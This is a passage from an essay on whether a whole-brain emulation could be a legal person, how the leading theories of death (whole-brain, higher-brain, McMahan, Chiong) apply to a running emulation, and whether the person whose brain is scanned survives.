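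The argument relies on treating a condition for remaining a person as sufficient for being one. Good eyesight isn't enough to get a driving licence, even though drivers who lose their sight lose their licence. Doctors apply the brain criterion to patients who are already natural persons, and use it only to determine when that status ends.

A defender could answer that a brain-dead patient on a ventilator has nearly everything a living patient has except a working brain, so the brain must make the difference. This is a fair point about human bodies, but it doesn't show that brain activity would be enough without the rest of the body, in a dish or on a computer.

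### The objection from bodily integration

Kataoka and colleagues accept, for present organoids, two objections that critics had already raised to the argument. One is that the brain criterion concerns only neural activity that integrates the body as a whole, because a natural person is an integrated organism. Present organoids are too immature to integrate a body.

Kataoka and colleagues expect this objection to weaken, partly because researchers are already connecting organoids to other tissue. One team grew brain organoids with optic vesicles, simple forerunners of eyes, that responded to light. Another joined brain and spinal cord organoids to clusters of human muscle cells, and a third linked seven types of organoid on a chip.

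The other reason is that the law requires little bodily function. Under the born alive rule in English common law, a premature infant who is born alive is a natural person, and a fetus can generally survive delivery from about 22 to 24 weeks. The American Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002 goes further by covering a born infant at any stage of development who shows breath, a heartbeat, a pulsating umbilical cord or voluntary muscle movement, however poor the infant's chances. Breathing and heartbeat are related to the brainstem, and researchers have already made brainstem organoids. If similar standards applied outside infancy, an organoid that integrated a fairly simple body might meet them.

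A complete emulation of an adult brain would not need to mature, because it would already include what the brain uses to run a body. With a simulated body, it could regulate breathing and posture from the start. But it would have no human body to integrate. Lower standards for infants don't solve this problem, because even a very premature infant is a whole human organism at an early stage, which a robot is not. The robot would show none of the four signs in the 2002 act.

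An emulation connected to the nerves of a living human body would come closer, but a court might decide that the natural person was the human being whose body it was, and that the emulation was an elaborate prosthesis.

The integration objection also relies on one account of why brain death is death. Britain's code of practice refers to consciousness and breathing, and Canadian doctors may not declare death if any consciousness remains. Someone who thinks consciousness is what matters has less reason to ask whether an emulation integrates a body and more reason to ask whether it is conscious.

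### The objection from legal birth

The other objection is that natural persons have to be born. The law typically defines birth as the partial or complete expulsion of a fetus from the womb. An organoid is not a fetus, since it can't develop into a whole human organism, and it grows in a dish rather than a womb. It couldn't be a natural person under current law, however sophisticated it became.

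According to Kataoka and colleagues, this definition of birth also faces challenges. In some fetal surgery, surgeons remove a fetus from the womb, operate on it and put it back. Under a literal reading of the law, the fetus would have been born and the woman would now have a newborn inside her. She would have to act as the child's guardian, which could conflict with her right to make decisions about her own body. Artificial wombs would raise similar problems. Anti-abortion campaigners in the United States also press for personhood to begin before birth. Kataoka and colleagues take no side in these disputes, but they argue that if the law stopped requiring viability and birth, there would be less reason to exclude an organoid that could integrate a simple body.

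Whether this objection applies to an emulation depends on whether the emulation is the source person. If it is, it meets the birth requirement, because the source person was born. This argument doesn't work for an organoid, because nobody thinks an organoid is the person who donated the cells. But if the emulation is the source person, that person's legal death also applies to it, and it would be hard to claim only the birth.

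If the emulation is someone new, it came into existence without anything like a birth. The disputes over fetal surgery and artificial wombs don't help much, because they concern when a developing human being becomes a person, and an emulation is not at any stage of that development. Legislators would have to invent another starting point for personhood, perhaps the date the emulation first ran.

### Where the comparison with organoids breaks down

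An organoid is living human tissue with the donor's genes, while an emulation has no cells or genes. The law already has rules for human tissue, and *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* reports that organoids currently count as property, like other human-derived materials.

Kataoka and colleagues worry that if researchers joined a mature brain organoid to other organs grown from the same donor's stem cells, they might have produced a living individual genetically identical to the donor. Many countries prohibit this as human reproductive cloning. An emulation copies the organisation of a person's brain, not their genome, so a ban on producing genetically identical human beings would probably not apply, although the emulation might resemble that person far more closely than a clone would.

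Present organoids have no psychological properties that Kataoka and colleagues recognise, while a successful emulation would have an adult's memories and could argue its own case. The organoid argument therefore applies well to emulations if legal status depends on what a brain does, but badly if it depends on being biologically human. At present, it depends on being human. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a survey of how legal personality might extend to machines, notes that most legal systems recognise natural persons because of "the simple fact of being human".

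### Personhood by grant

Those legal systems also recognise juridical persons, which are non-human entities, such as companies, with certain legal rights and duties. A juridical person need not be born, have a body or be alive. An emulation that could not be a natural person might still become a juridical one.

Kataoka and colleagues compare three theories of why companies qualify:

- On the aggregate theory, a company's personhood stands for the legal relations among the people with a stake in it. This would not suit an organoid, and it wouldn't suit a single emulation either.
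- On the real entity theory, a company deserves personhood because of its own characteristics. A future organoid that felt pleasure or pain might qualify in this way, and so might an emulation that did.
- On the artificial person theory, personhood is a fiction that lawmakers create for a purpose. Almost anything could qualify, provided that lawmakers had a practical reason.

New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017, based on the Māori understanding of the river as a living entity that people cannot own. Guardians act in the river's interests. A similar arrangement might suit an emulation too impaired to represent itself.

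Lavazza and Pizzetti object to legal personhood for organoids, arguing that it would put detached human tissue on a level with whole human beings and so reduce human dignity. Kataoka and colleagues reply that companies have legal personhood and nobody thinks this insults human beings. The objection works only against making organoids *natural* persons. The reply seems right, and it is at least as strong for an emulation, which isn't a detached part of anyone's body.

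Chesterman is more wary of personhood for machines. He argues that most states could grant it to AI systems, that none has to, and that for now all should refrain. One of his concerns is that companies could use it to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for any damage it caused, though the car might own nothing. A company that ran emulations as workers could make the same argument. But Chesterman distinguishes such instrumental reasons from inherent ones, which concern who deserves recognition for their own sake, and the case for an emulation would rest mainly on inherent reasons.

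McClellan (2011), in *Out of the Chinese Room, Into the Courtroom*, argues that a computer that claimed to be conscious would have more in common with natural persons than with any other kind of legal person. A company is a group of humans under a shared identity, and a ship is treated as a person so that its owners can be brought to court. A machine that asked a court to protect its existence would be acting much like an independent adult. McClellan, then a law student, was writing about AI, but her argument fits an emulation better because an emulation would also have a human's memories and attachments. Legislatures decide who becomes a juridical person, so she expects the matter to be settled by how human such machines seem to the public.

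### Property, protected non-person or person

Of these authors, only Muzyka (2013) has considered emulations in particular. *The Right to be Uploaded*, a short speculative essay, sets out three legal options.

The first option is to treat the emulation as property, probably intellectual property. Its owner could pause, rewind, alter or erase it, and Muzyka expects that many owners would abuse this power. As a variant, the law could treat the emulation as human remains, which people may not desecrate. He imagines a family that keeps a dead relative's emulation at home and switches it on only for birthdays and anniversaries, which he thinks could drive it insane.

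Of these proposals, the variant comes closest to treating an emulation as dead, but it is a poor fit. Laws on human remains protect what is left of a body, while an emulation is a new model built from information about one, so it is more like a person's diaries than their ashes. Rules against desecration are also based on the assumption that remains feel nothing, whereas in Muzyka's example the emulation itself suffers the harm.

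Muzyka's second option is to give the emulation some legal protection without making it a person. The law might forbid harmful alterations and allow people to dispose of an emulation only in specified circumstances, much as it regulates the treatment of livestock. He claims, without giving evidence, that most lawyers of his day would see an emulation this way because they tie personhood to having a body and human parents.

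The third option is personhood. Muzyka argues that someone with a prosthetic arm is still a human being, so someone with a prosthetic brain should be one too. The analogy doesn't settle the question, because a person who receives a prosthetic arm is still there to own it, whereas an emulation replaces everything at once, and it is disputed whether anyone remains to own the prosthesis.

Muzyka notes that if the emulation is legally the source person, it keeps their property and debts, and there is nothing to inherit. This would conflict with the source person's death certificate, and the heirs might have divided the estate decades before the emulation first ran.

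A different scanning method might leave the source person alive, and Muzyka suggests three options for that case. Engineers could keep the emulation paused until the original dies. The law could treat the emulation as an adolescent under the original's guardianship for three to five years. Or the law could treat it as an independent adult from the start, with legal status similar to a grown-up descendant's but without the original's copyrights or company board seats.

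The descendant model also avoids the problem with the UDDA. A descendant has a life of its own, so the source person's death record would not apply to it. But the descendant would have no automatic claim to the source person's property, and people who paid to be emulated might not accept that.

### American laws against AI personhood

Two American states have ruled out personhood for some non-human entities, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026). Idaho's 2022 law provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Under Utah's 2024 law, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in", a longer list that also includes AI. North Dakota considered a similar ban that also covered corporations, but its legislature replaced it with a general definition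 of "person" before passing the bill.

The legislators don't seem to have been thinking about emulations. Tammy Nichols, the sponsor of Idaho's bill, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. But courts would have to apply the enacted text, which might cover an emulation in two ways.

A court could reasonably decide either way on whether an emulation counts as artificial intelligence. An emulation is intelligent software, but its intelligence came from a human brain, and nobody designed or trained it. *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2014) names the two separately and considers the legal implications of granting personhood to either.

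The term "inanimate objects" in Idaho's law may be harder for an emulation to avoid. The easiest way for an emulation to avoid being legally dead is to say that it was never alive, but "inanimate" means not alive, so an opponent in Idaho could use that defence against it. The emulation might answer that it is a process rather than an object, or that "inanimate" means unable to think or act. These are respectable arguments, but the legislature has told judges to be strict.

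The emulation's best hope would be to persuade a court that it is the source person, and so a human being who was a person all along. In Idaho, it could add that the statute forbids *granting* personhood, while it is asking the court to recognise personhood it already has. Utah's lawmakers ruled out that argument by also forbidding officials to recognise personhood. But Utah's ban applies only to the entities it lists, so a court that accepted the emulation as a human being would have no reason to apply it. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, described it as identifying personhood with "a human being, and that's it", which would help the emulation only if the court had already accepted that it was a human being.

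Corporations remain persons in both states. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, thinks Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI systems might operate. If she is right, an emulation might be able to hold property or sign contracts through a company. But the rights would belong to the company and would not stop whoever controlled the hardware from deleting the emulation.

Neither statute seems to rule out Muzyka's second option. States punish cruelty to animals without making animals legal persons, and Idaho and Utah could presumably likewise forbid people to torture or erase an emulation.

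## What do the main theories of death say about an emulation?

The UDDA doesn't explain why losing circulation or brain function counts as death. Philosophers and doctors have offered several theories to justify the criteria, and we can apply each to a running emulation. Some of the conclusions depend on whether the emulation is conscious, which is a separate question.

### The organism as a whole

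Bernat, Culver and Gert proposed the best-known theory of death in 1981. It defines death as the irreversible loss of the functioning of the organism as a whole. On this theory, an organism dies when its parts irreversibly stop working together as a unit that maintains itself, even if some parts still work. A kidney, for example, can survive in someone else after its donor has died.

Bernat and his colleagues add that in human beings, the brain coordinates the body's functions. It drives breathing and regulates blood pressure, temperature and hormones. They argue that when the whole brain stops, the organism as a whole has stopped functioning too, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. In *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, they conclude that a person is dead "when and only when" the entire brain has permanently ceased to function.

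An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that, on this definition, only organisms and their living parts literally die, while machines, cultures and ideas "live and die only figuratively". An organism takes energy from its surroundings and uses it to maintain its own structure. A computer running an emulation also takes in energy, but doesn't use it to repair its processors. A simulated body could digest simulated food and heal simulated wounds, but this would not maintain anything physical. So on this theory, the emulation seems to be neither alive nor dead.

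Peter van Inwagen's view that a functioning brain is enough for an organism to continue doesn't support counting the emulation as an organism, because no living part of the original organism is left. His view would apply to a brain kept alive in a tank, which would be the original organism reduced to a brain. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Brain Death*, a 2006 talk, rejects even this, replying that an isolated living brain is an organ, and no more an organism than an isolated living heart.

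The presidential commission behind the UDDA treated the heart, lungs and brain as one system, in which the failure of any of them soon stops the others. On this view, tests of circulation and tests of brain function are two ways of detecting the same event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this leaves it unclear whether someone could irreversibly lose circulation and still have brain function. The question hardly matters for patients, but an emulation might have brain function without circulation, and a theory that assumes the two go together cannot settle whether it is dead.

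### Bodies that stay integrated after brain death

The main objection to Bernat and his colleagues is that a body can stay integrated without a functioning brain. Much of the evidence comes from the neurologist Alan Shewmon, who once defended brain death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his findings, bodies that meet the whole-brain criterion can absorb nutrients, recycle cellular waste, heal wounds, fight infections and respond to surgical incisions with stress hormones. A few have grown, gone through puberty or carried a pregnancy.

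McMahan, in *An Alternative to Brain Death* (2006), explains that organs send signals to one another, so the body can coordinate itself without a central controller. Shewmon also points to patients whose brains are alive but cut off from the body by a high spinal cord injury or severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. Their bodies stay integrated too.

Jahi McMath's case shows how long this can last. According to lecture slides by the philosopher John Lizza (2015), doctors declared her brain-dead on 12 December 2013. Her family went to court, arguing that the declaration violated their religious freedom and privacy, and won an extension until 7 January 2014. On 5 January the hospital released her to the county coroner, who released her to her mother. She was then moved to New Jersey, where machines supported her body in an apartment. She was declared dead again in 2018, more than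 four years after the first declaration.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, whom Lizza quotes, thought keeping her body on machines was ethically wrong because brain death is death. In *Abortion, Brain Death, and Coercion*, Nair-Collins (2023) objects that corpses don't grow, mature sexually or gestate fetuses. He adds that some brain-dead patients are more stable on a ventilator at home than dying patients in intensive care who are certainly alive.

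Pregnancies in brain-dead women are perhaps the hardest cases to explain if brain death is death. Doctors kept Robyn Benson, a brain-dead Canadian woman, on a ventilator for seven weeks until they delivered her son in February 2014. In *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (1995), McMahan finds it implausible that a fetus in such a case has been incubating in a corpse.

Defenders of the whole-brain criterion have two main replies. Some deny that the functions on Shewmon's list are integrative. Others, including Daniel Sulmasy, say that a living organism must integrate *itself*, that self-integration comes in degrees, and that a body that depends too heavily on technology falls below the threshold for being alive. But a conscious patient who needs a ventilator is alive, and so is an early embryo, which has no brain and depends completely on its mother's body. It is hard to set a threshold that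 counts both of them as alive and brain-dead bodies as dead.

Any one of Shewmon's cases might rest on a mistaken diagnosis, but there are many of them, and together they seem to refute the claim that a human body can't stay integrated without its brain. This makes it harder to show that an emulation is alive. If the body can be a living organism without the brain, the brain's organisation is not what makes something an organism, and a model that copies only that organisation is further from being one.

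### The drive to breathe

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, offered another justification in 2008. It argued that an organism has to do a certain kind of work to stay alive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, this work has three parts:

- The organism is receptive to stimuli from its surroundings.
- It can act on the world to get what it needs.
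- It has a basic felt need that drives it to act.

Consciousness and unassisted breathing are each signs of all three. A patient who has permanently lost both no longer does this work and, on the Council's view, is dead.

A robot controlled by an emulation could meet the first two conditions. Its cameras and microphones would make it receptive, and it could find a socket and plug itself in when its battery ran low. A robot vacuum cleaner also meets these two conditions, but it doesn't meet the third, the felt need. Whether the emulation meets the third depends on whether it feels anything.

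An animal's felt needs usually track its real ones, but this might not hold for an emulation with a simulated body. The emulation might gasp when simulated carbon dioxide built up, although nothing in the computer needs air. It wouldn't notice if the building's power supply were about to fail, although it needs electricity to keep running. Engineers could connect felt needs to real ones by making the emulation feel hungry when the backup generator ran low on fuel, but they would then be designing the drive themselves.

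The Council was describing organisms, so its theory doesn't strictly apply to an emulation. A looser reading of the theory, as an account of what living things do, would support calling an emulation alive if the emulation felt a need and could act on it.

Critics call the three conditions ad hoc, and some argue that integration is more basic, because something must be alive before it can work to stay alive. Defenders reply that the conditions come from a principled biology that takes seriously how an organism interacts with its environment. The critics' point seems stronger for an emulation than for a patient, who was certainly alive at some point. An emulation could do everything that keeps it running without ever having been alive.

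### Circulation and resistance to decay

Some critics of brain death want to return to circulation and breathing alone as the criterion for death. They define death itself as the loss of the ability to resist entropy, the tendency of ordered things to fall into disorder. In Nair-Collins's version, an organism has died when it can no longer restore homeostasis, the stable internal conditions it needs. A tree has no heart or lungs, but it is alive because it maintains itself. Circulation matters in human beings because our bodies can't maintain themselves for long without it. On this theory, an emulation's lack of circulation and breathing doesn't by itself make it dead.

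This also puts an emulation outside the theory, because an emulation isn't an organism and so can't be one that has lost the ability to restore homeostasis.

One objection to the circulatory criterion is that it could, in principle, count someone as dead who was still conscious. A conscious emulation would be an example, since it would have no blood. A severed head on a pump does not quite qualify, because blood still flows through it. A defender could reply that the criterion applies only to organisms. This avoids the absurd conclusion that a conscious emulation is dead, but the criterion then cannot be used to decide whether any emulation is dead or alive.

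The more practical objection is that surgeons could no longer take organs from brain-dead donors without breaking the dead donor rule. Some defenders would drop the rule and let donors consent in advance to donation that ends their biological life.

### The capacity for consciousness

Many philosophers support the higher-brain view, which identifies death with the irreversible loss of the capacity for consciousness. They disagree about what we essentially are, and their answers lead to different verdicts on an emulation.

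Some hold that we are persons, meaning beings who are aware of themselves over time and can reason and act morally. That definition doesn't mention neurons, so a conscious, self-aware emulation would seem to satisfy it. Robert Veatch instead holds that we are human beings, meaning members of our species who have the capacity for consciousness. An emulation is probably not a member of any species, so his view excludes it even if it is conscious. Others say that we are embodied minds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as brains, or parts of brains, with the capacity for consciousness. Read literally, this also excludes anything without a brain.

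If an emulation is not conscious, it isn't dead even under the first version, because it never had a capacity for consciousness to lose.

The usual objection to the higher-brain view is that some breathing bodies would count as dead. A patient in a vegetative state may have lost all awareness while the brainstem still drives breathing, and few people would bury someone who was breathing. Another objection is that no validated test exists for the irreversible loss of consciousness, partly because patients can be aware without showing it. Supporters can answer that the lack of a test is a problem with diagnosing death rather than with defining it. The objection about breathing bodies is more serious, and it led McMahan to conclude that two different things can die.

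Veatch also defends the view on moral grounds. He argues that when we ask whether someone has died, we are asking whether it is now appropriate to stop treatment, bury the body, mourn and pass on property. He calls these "death behaviors" and thinks they become appropriate once consciousness is permanently lost. Critics reply that gnats and clover also die, and that we can say so without making a moral judgement.

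If Veatch is right, the literal argument is circular. Its last step is that an emulation lacks moral status because it is dead, but on Veatch's account we would need to judge the emulation's moral status before we could say whether it was dead.

### Organism and person

McMahan argues that a person and a human organism are different things, so each needs its own account of death. The organism dies when its parts irreversibly stop working together, and the person dies when the parts of the brain that produce consciousness can no longer do so. The two deaths usually happen close together, but in a vegetative state the person may be dead while the organism is still alive. This account therefore avoids the main objection to the higher-brain view, which is that it counts a breathing body as a corpse.

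He gives two arguments for the separation. In the first, surgeons move your brain into the body of your identical twin, whose own brain has been destroyed. Someone wakes up with your memories and believes they are you, and most people would agree. Your old organism is lying on another table, so you and it are in different places and can't be identical. Since a thing can't stop being itself and continue to exist, you never were identical with that organism.

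The second argument uses a real condition called dicephalus, in which conjoined twins have two heads on one torso. McMahan, in *Brain death, cortical death and persistent vegetative state*, points out that there seem to be two persons but only one organism. The twins can't both be identical with that organism, because they would then be identical with each other. McMahan finds it very hard to believe the alternative, that the twins are two overlapping organisms.

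On this theory, an emulation can't die in the sense that an organism dies. If it is conscious, it could be alive in the sense that a person is, which for McMahan just means that the person exists. He adds that, "as things stand at present", a person can exist only while their organism is alive, which seems to allow that a person could exist without a living organism in other circumstances. But he also thinks that perfect duplicates of someone's cerebral hemispheres, the two large halves of the upper brain, would produce a new mind. On that view, a conscious emulation would be a new subject whose life began when the program first ran.

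W. R. Carter objects that the theory implies too many minds. If you have a toothache and your organism shares your brain, then your organism seems to have a toothache too, so two things are in pain. McMahan replies that organisms don't have psychological properties, and that we speak figuratively when we say a body is hungry. Carter answers that dogs are organisms and surely feel pain. McMahan accepts that a dog, too, is distinct from its organism. He admits that nobody who separates persons from organisms has adequately explained how the two are related.

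The distinction may be easier to accept for an emulation, because people already distinguish a program from the computer that runs it. But Carter could ask whether the computer also has the emulation's toothache, and the answer is no clearer than for a body.

Green and Wikler defended brain death by appeal to personal identity. In a reply, *Brain death and personal existence*, Brody suggests asking whether a person still exists in connection with a particular body. This makes the death of the source person's body easy to describe, since nobody exists in connection with it any more, but it doesn't settle whether somebody exists in connection with the computer.

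### A brainstem replaced by a device

So far, the organism theories exclude an emulation because of its material, or at least because it isn't alive the way tissue is. A thought experiment about an artificial brainstem suggests that the material matters less than this implies.

Suppose an illness destroys a patient's brainstem but leaves the rest of the brain intact. Surgeons fit a device that takes over the brainstem's work, keeping the cerebral hemispheres awake, driving breathing, regulating blood pressure and relaying signals to and from the body. The patient wakes up and asks for a glass of water. No such device exists, but if one did, nobody who met this patient would think they were dead, even though their natural brainstem had permanently stopped working.

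The idea has a long history in the debate. McMahan credits Michael Green and Daniel Wikler with an early suggestion, in 1980, that intensive care already acts as an external substitute for the brainstem's control of the body. His own version is aimed at people who say that the brain must do at least some of the controlling. It goes as follows:

1. Machines have taken over all but one of the brain's critical functions in regulating the body.
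2. At the moment when the brain is about to lose the last one, a device takes over that function perfectly.
3. The rest of the body carries on exactly as before.

If life required regulation by the brain, the patient would die at step 2. McMahan finds it very hard to believe that such a small change could make the difference between life and death. This patient need not be conscious, so his argument concerns the life of the organism. In the version where the patient asks for water, the patient also has a living mind.

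Locked-in patients are a real example of a similar problem. They are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and in some of them the brain regulates no more of the body than it does in some brain-dead patients. McMahan argues that defenders of the whole-brain criterion officially hold that life depends on integration, but count locked-in patients as alive because they are conscious. These defenders seem to be using two criteria, one for organisms and one for minds.

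Christopher Tollefsen (2016) takes the other side. He says philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas tend to agree that a transplanted hand can become part of its new owner, while a prosthetic limb of plastic and metal never integrates as living tissue can. By the same reasoning, an artificial brainstem would never be part of the patient. This may be right, but it doesn't make the patient dead, since people live with the help of ventilators that aren't part of them either. The patient would still feel thirst even if the device remained a tool.

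The brainstem's supporting functions must be performed, then, but it doesn't seem to matter what the thing performing them is made of. McMahan compares the part of the brainstem that controls wakefulness to an on-off switch, which allows consciousness without adding to its contents. But he accepts that the brainstem might also influence our emotions, or even contain some of our mental states. If it does contain mental states, the device would replace part of the patient's mind, and the example would be less clear.

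Now suppose the surgeons also replace the hemispheres, so that a computer does the work of the entire brain inside a living body. The body still breathes, digests and heals. If Shewmon is right, it was a living organism before the computer was connected, and it still is. Whether anyone is conscious in it is a separate question, and we can't settle it from the artificial brainstem case, because that patient kept their natural hemispheres.

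Bernat accepts that machines may take over some of the brain's regulation of the body, but claims that the brain's awareness and sentience "cannot be reproduced or simulated by any machine." McMahan grants this for the sake of argument, since awareness doesn't regulate the body and so has no bearing on whether the organism is alive. For an emulation, though, the whole dispute is whether a machine can reproduce awareness. If Bernat is right, the computer in the skull could at best regulate the body very well, without being aware.

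The last step removes the body and keeps the computer running. This leaves an emulation, and the organism that the earlier devices kept alive is gone. The thought experiment shows that a living patient can survive the loss of natural brainstem function, but it relies throughout on the patient's living body and hemispheres, so it doesn't extend to a bare emulation. Only an appeal to consciousness could extend the argument that far.

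### If death has no strict definition

Winston Chiong argued in 2005 that attempts to define death have failed because death has no definition. Definitions based on the organism imply that a severed head that still blinks and feels might not be alive, while those based on the person imply that a breathing patient in a vegetative state is dead. Chiong thinks "death" is like Wittgenstein's example of "game", a word for things that overlap in various ways but have no one feature common to all of them.

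The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists features that count towards being dead: unconsciousness, no effort to breathe, no heartbeat, inertness, no integrated bodily functions, an inability to grow, and decay. Something with all these features is certainly dead, but there is no fixed list of which ones are required.

A running emulation has some features of living things but not others. It has no heartbeat and doesn't grow as an organism does, and a bare model has no bodily functions to integrate. But it isn't inert or decaying, and one with a modelled brainstem may try to breathe. Chiong doesn't give these features equal weight. He considers consciousness central, so consciousness alone may be enough to make something alive.

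On this view, a conscious emulation would probably be alive. An unconscious one would not, even if it talked well, since Chiong remarks that some complex and responsive robots are "intuitively not alive". The unconscious emulation wouldn't be dead either, unless something can be dead without ever having lived.

Critics reply that failing to find a definition so far doesn't prove that none exists, and Shewmon thinks an adequate one does. Chiong's supporters can point to the counterexamples that each leading definition still faces. Emulations raise a further worry, because our sense of which features are central comes from humans and other animals, in which consciousness has always come with a living body. People might weigh the features differently once they had met something conscious without a living body.

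None of these theories implies that a running emulation is dead. The closest argument for that conclusion is that the emulation is the source person, whose organism has died. But anyone who thinks we are organisms should deny that the emulation is the source person. Someone who thinks we are minds can instead deny that the person died when the organism did.

| Theory | What must cease | Verdict on a running emulation |
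|---|---|---|
| Integrated functioning (Bernat, Culver and Gert) | The functioning of the organism as a whole | Outside the theory |
| Vital work (President's Council) | The organism's receptivity, action on the world and felt need | Outside the theory; alive on a looser reading if it feels a need and can act on it |
| Circulatory view | The organism's ability to restore homeostasis, which in humans depends on circulation | Outside the theory |
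| Higher-brain view | The capacity for consciousness | Alive if conscious, on versions that don't require a human being or a brain; otherwise outside the theory |
| McMahan: the organism | The integrated functioning of its parts | Outside the theory |
| McMahan: the person | The capacity for consciousness in the parts that realise the mind | Alive if conscious, but as a new subject; otherwise outside the theory |
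| Death as a cluster (Chiong) | No fixed list, though consciousness is central | Probably alive if conscious; otherwise neither alive nor dead |

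## Does the person whose brain was scanned die?

Someone who thinks we are minds can deny that the source person died with their body, but must then explain how a mind gets from a brain into a computer. Whether the person dies may depend on whether engineers scan the brain after its owner's legal death, destroy a living brain by scanning it, or scan a living brain without harming it. No court seems to have ruled on any of these cases, so the legal conclusions here are inferences from existing rules.

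### Three kinds of scan and the law

A scan done after legal death raises few new legal questions. The person's recorded time of death stays the same even if the scan happens fifty years later. The scan can't be homicide because the person is already legally dead, though cutting up the brain without permission could break the rules on human remains. The person's marriage and employment end, and their heirs inherit.

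Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, reports that the law treats frozen people as anatomical donations without rights. This helps them in one way, because life insurance can pay for the preservation only if they are legally dead. It is harder for them to reserve money for a later life instead of leaving it to their heirs. Cerullo mentions a proposal to limit how much someone could leave in trust for their own revival, with the rest going to the heirs.

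A scan that destroyed a living brain would be a killing. People might still want one because the brain deteriorates during the wait for legal death. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* reports that in animal studies, preservation starts under deep anaesthesia while the heart is still beating. If a team did this to a person, the preservative would probably stop circulation and brain function before the team had imaged any neurons. Legally, the person would die at that moment and the team would be responsible. In most legal systems, the person's consent would not be a defence.

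In the early 1990s the California courts rejected a request from Thomas Donaldson, who had an inoperable brain tumour, to let a cryonics organisation remove and freeze his head before the tumour killed him and to protect its staff from prosecution.

Assisted dying might offer a narrower route. Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues asked 334 American doctors about a terminally ill patient who has taken lethal medication and lost consciousness. Of the doctors, 44.3 per cent thought it should probably or definitely be legal to begin preservation before the patient's heart stopped, and 28.8 per cent thought it should not. Zeleznikow-Johnston openly campaigns for brain preservation and invites others to repeat the survey. The patient in the question was also about to die, so the answers are weak evidence of what doctors would think about healthy volunteers.

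A scanning team charged with murder probably wouldn't be acquitted just because the emulation testified that it was the supposed victim and had survived. Homicide is the killing of a human being, and the court would have a dead human body whose brain the defendants had destroyed. The prosecution could win without taking a position on personal identity.

If the law treated the scan as killing the person, their estate would pass to their heirs from the day of the procedure. Many legal systems stop killers from inheriting from their victims, so a daughter who had helped run the scanner could lose her share. The estate would have to pay the person's debts, and the emulation would have no claim to the person's salary.

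If the source person survives the scan, they have not died and their heirs inherit nothing. No existing scanner could record a living human brain in the necessary detail. If one could, the source person would still be bound by their contracts, but the emulation would not be, because it would remember signing them without having done so. Anyone who later killed the source person would be guilty of homicide, and the emulation's existence would not be a defence.

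In all three cases, whether a person is legally dead depends on the state of their body. This is convenient for courts, but it would be a mistake if a person could survive without that body.

### Minds, organisms and brains

Surviving, in the strict sense, means being numerically identical to someone who exists later, that is, being the very same person and not just exactly like them. Two copies of today's newspaper are exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical because there are two of them.

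The usual argument that a person survives a scan is based on psychological continuity. Max More (1994), in *The Terminus of the Self*, explains that on this view, you are the person you were ten years ago because a chain of overlapping memories, intentions, abilities and values connects you. You may have little in common with yourself at age five, but each stage of your life shares a lot with the next. The view doesn't require the same body, the same atoms or an unbroken stream of consciousness. On this view, an accurate emulation would continue the chain, so the source person would survive.

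There is good evidence that a person can survive a complete pause in brain activity. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Cerullo infers that a person persists as physical structure while the activity is stopped. That seems right, but in these patients the same brain starts working again, so their survival doesn't show that a person could survive the destruction of their brain.

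Eric Olson, perhaps the best-known defender of the view that we are organisms, argues that you are the human animal sitting in your chair. That animal has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If you were something else, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and it is hard to see how you could know which one you were.

If a person is a human organism, as Olson holds, the source person dies when the organism does, and the emulation is someone else who mistakenly remembers being them. An uncomfortable consequence of this view is that if surgeons moved only your cerebrum, the upper part of your brain, into another body, you would stay behind without it and someone else would wake up with your memories.

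McMahan avoids this consequence. On his embodied mind view, you continue to exist as long as enough of your brain does and it can still produce consciousness. The contents of your mind can change a great deal, so a person with severe dementia is still the same person. An emulation has the contents of the source person's mind but none of the original brain, so it would not be that person. The source person might have died even before the scan, if their brain could no longer produce consciousness.

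Olson and McMahan would both conclude that the source person doesn't survive as the emulation. Only the psychological view allows the person to survive this way, and its main difficulty is that one scan can produce more than one emulation.

### The duplication objection

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives an argument for pessimism about destructive scanning, which runs roughly as follows:

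1. If a scan leaves the source person alive, the emulation is not the source person, who is still sitting in the chair.
2. A destructive scan produces the emulation in the same way, and the only difference is what happens to the original brain.
3. Destroying the original brain can't turn a copy into the source person.
4. So after a destructive scan, the emulation isn't the source person either.

Engineers could also run two emulations from the same data. Both would continue the source person's psychology equally well, but they would be two people, since one could stop while the other carried on. As with McMahan's conjoined twins, they can't both be identical to the same thing. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* compares this kind of division to an early embryo splitting into identical twins, neither of which is numerically identical to the original embryo.

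One reply is to reject step 3. Perhaps you survive as whoever continues you best, as long as no one else continues you equally well. After a destructive scan, the emulation is the only candidate, so you survive as it. If the scan leaves you alive, you are a better candidate than the emulation. This fits what many people would say about each case, but it makes your survival depend on events that don't affect you. If engineers in another city had started a second emulation at the same moment as the first, you would have died in the destructive scan, even though the first emulation would be exactly the same.

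Others accept that a person can branch. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this view, held by Cerullo and Keith Wiley, in which each branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination would be a death. This allows the source person to continue in both emulations, but it means giving up the ordinary idea that one person can't become two. On this view, someone who was scanned last week and is dying today would still die, because they are already a separate branch.

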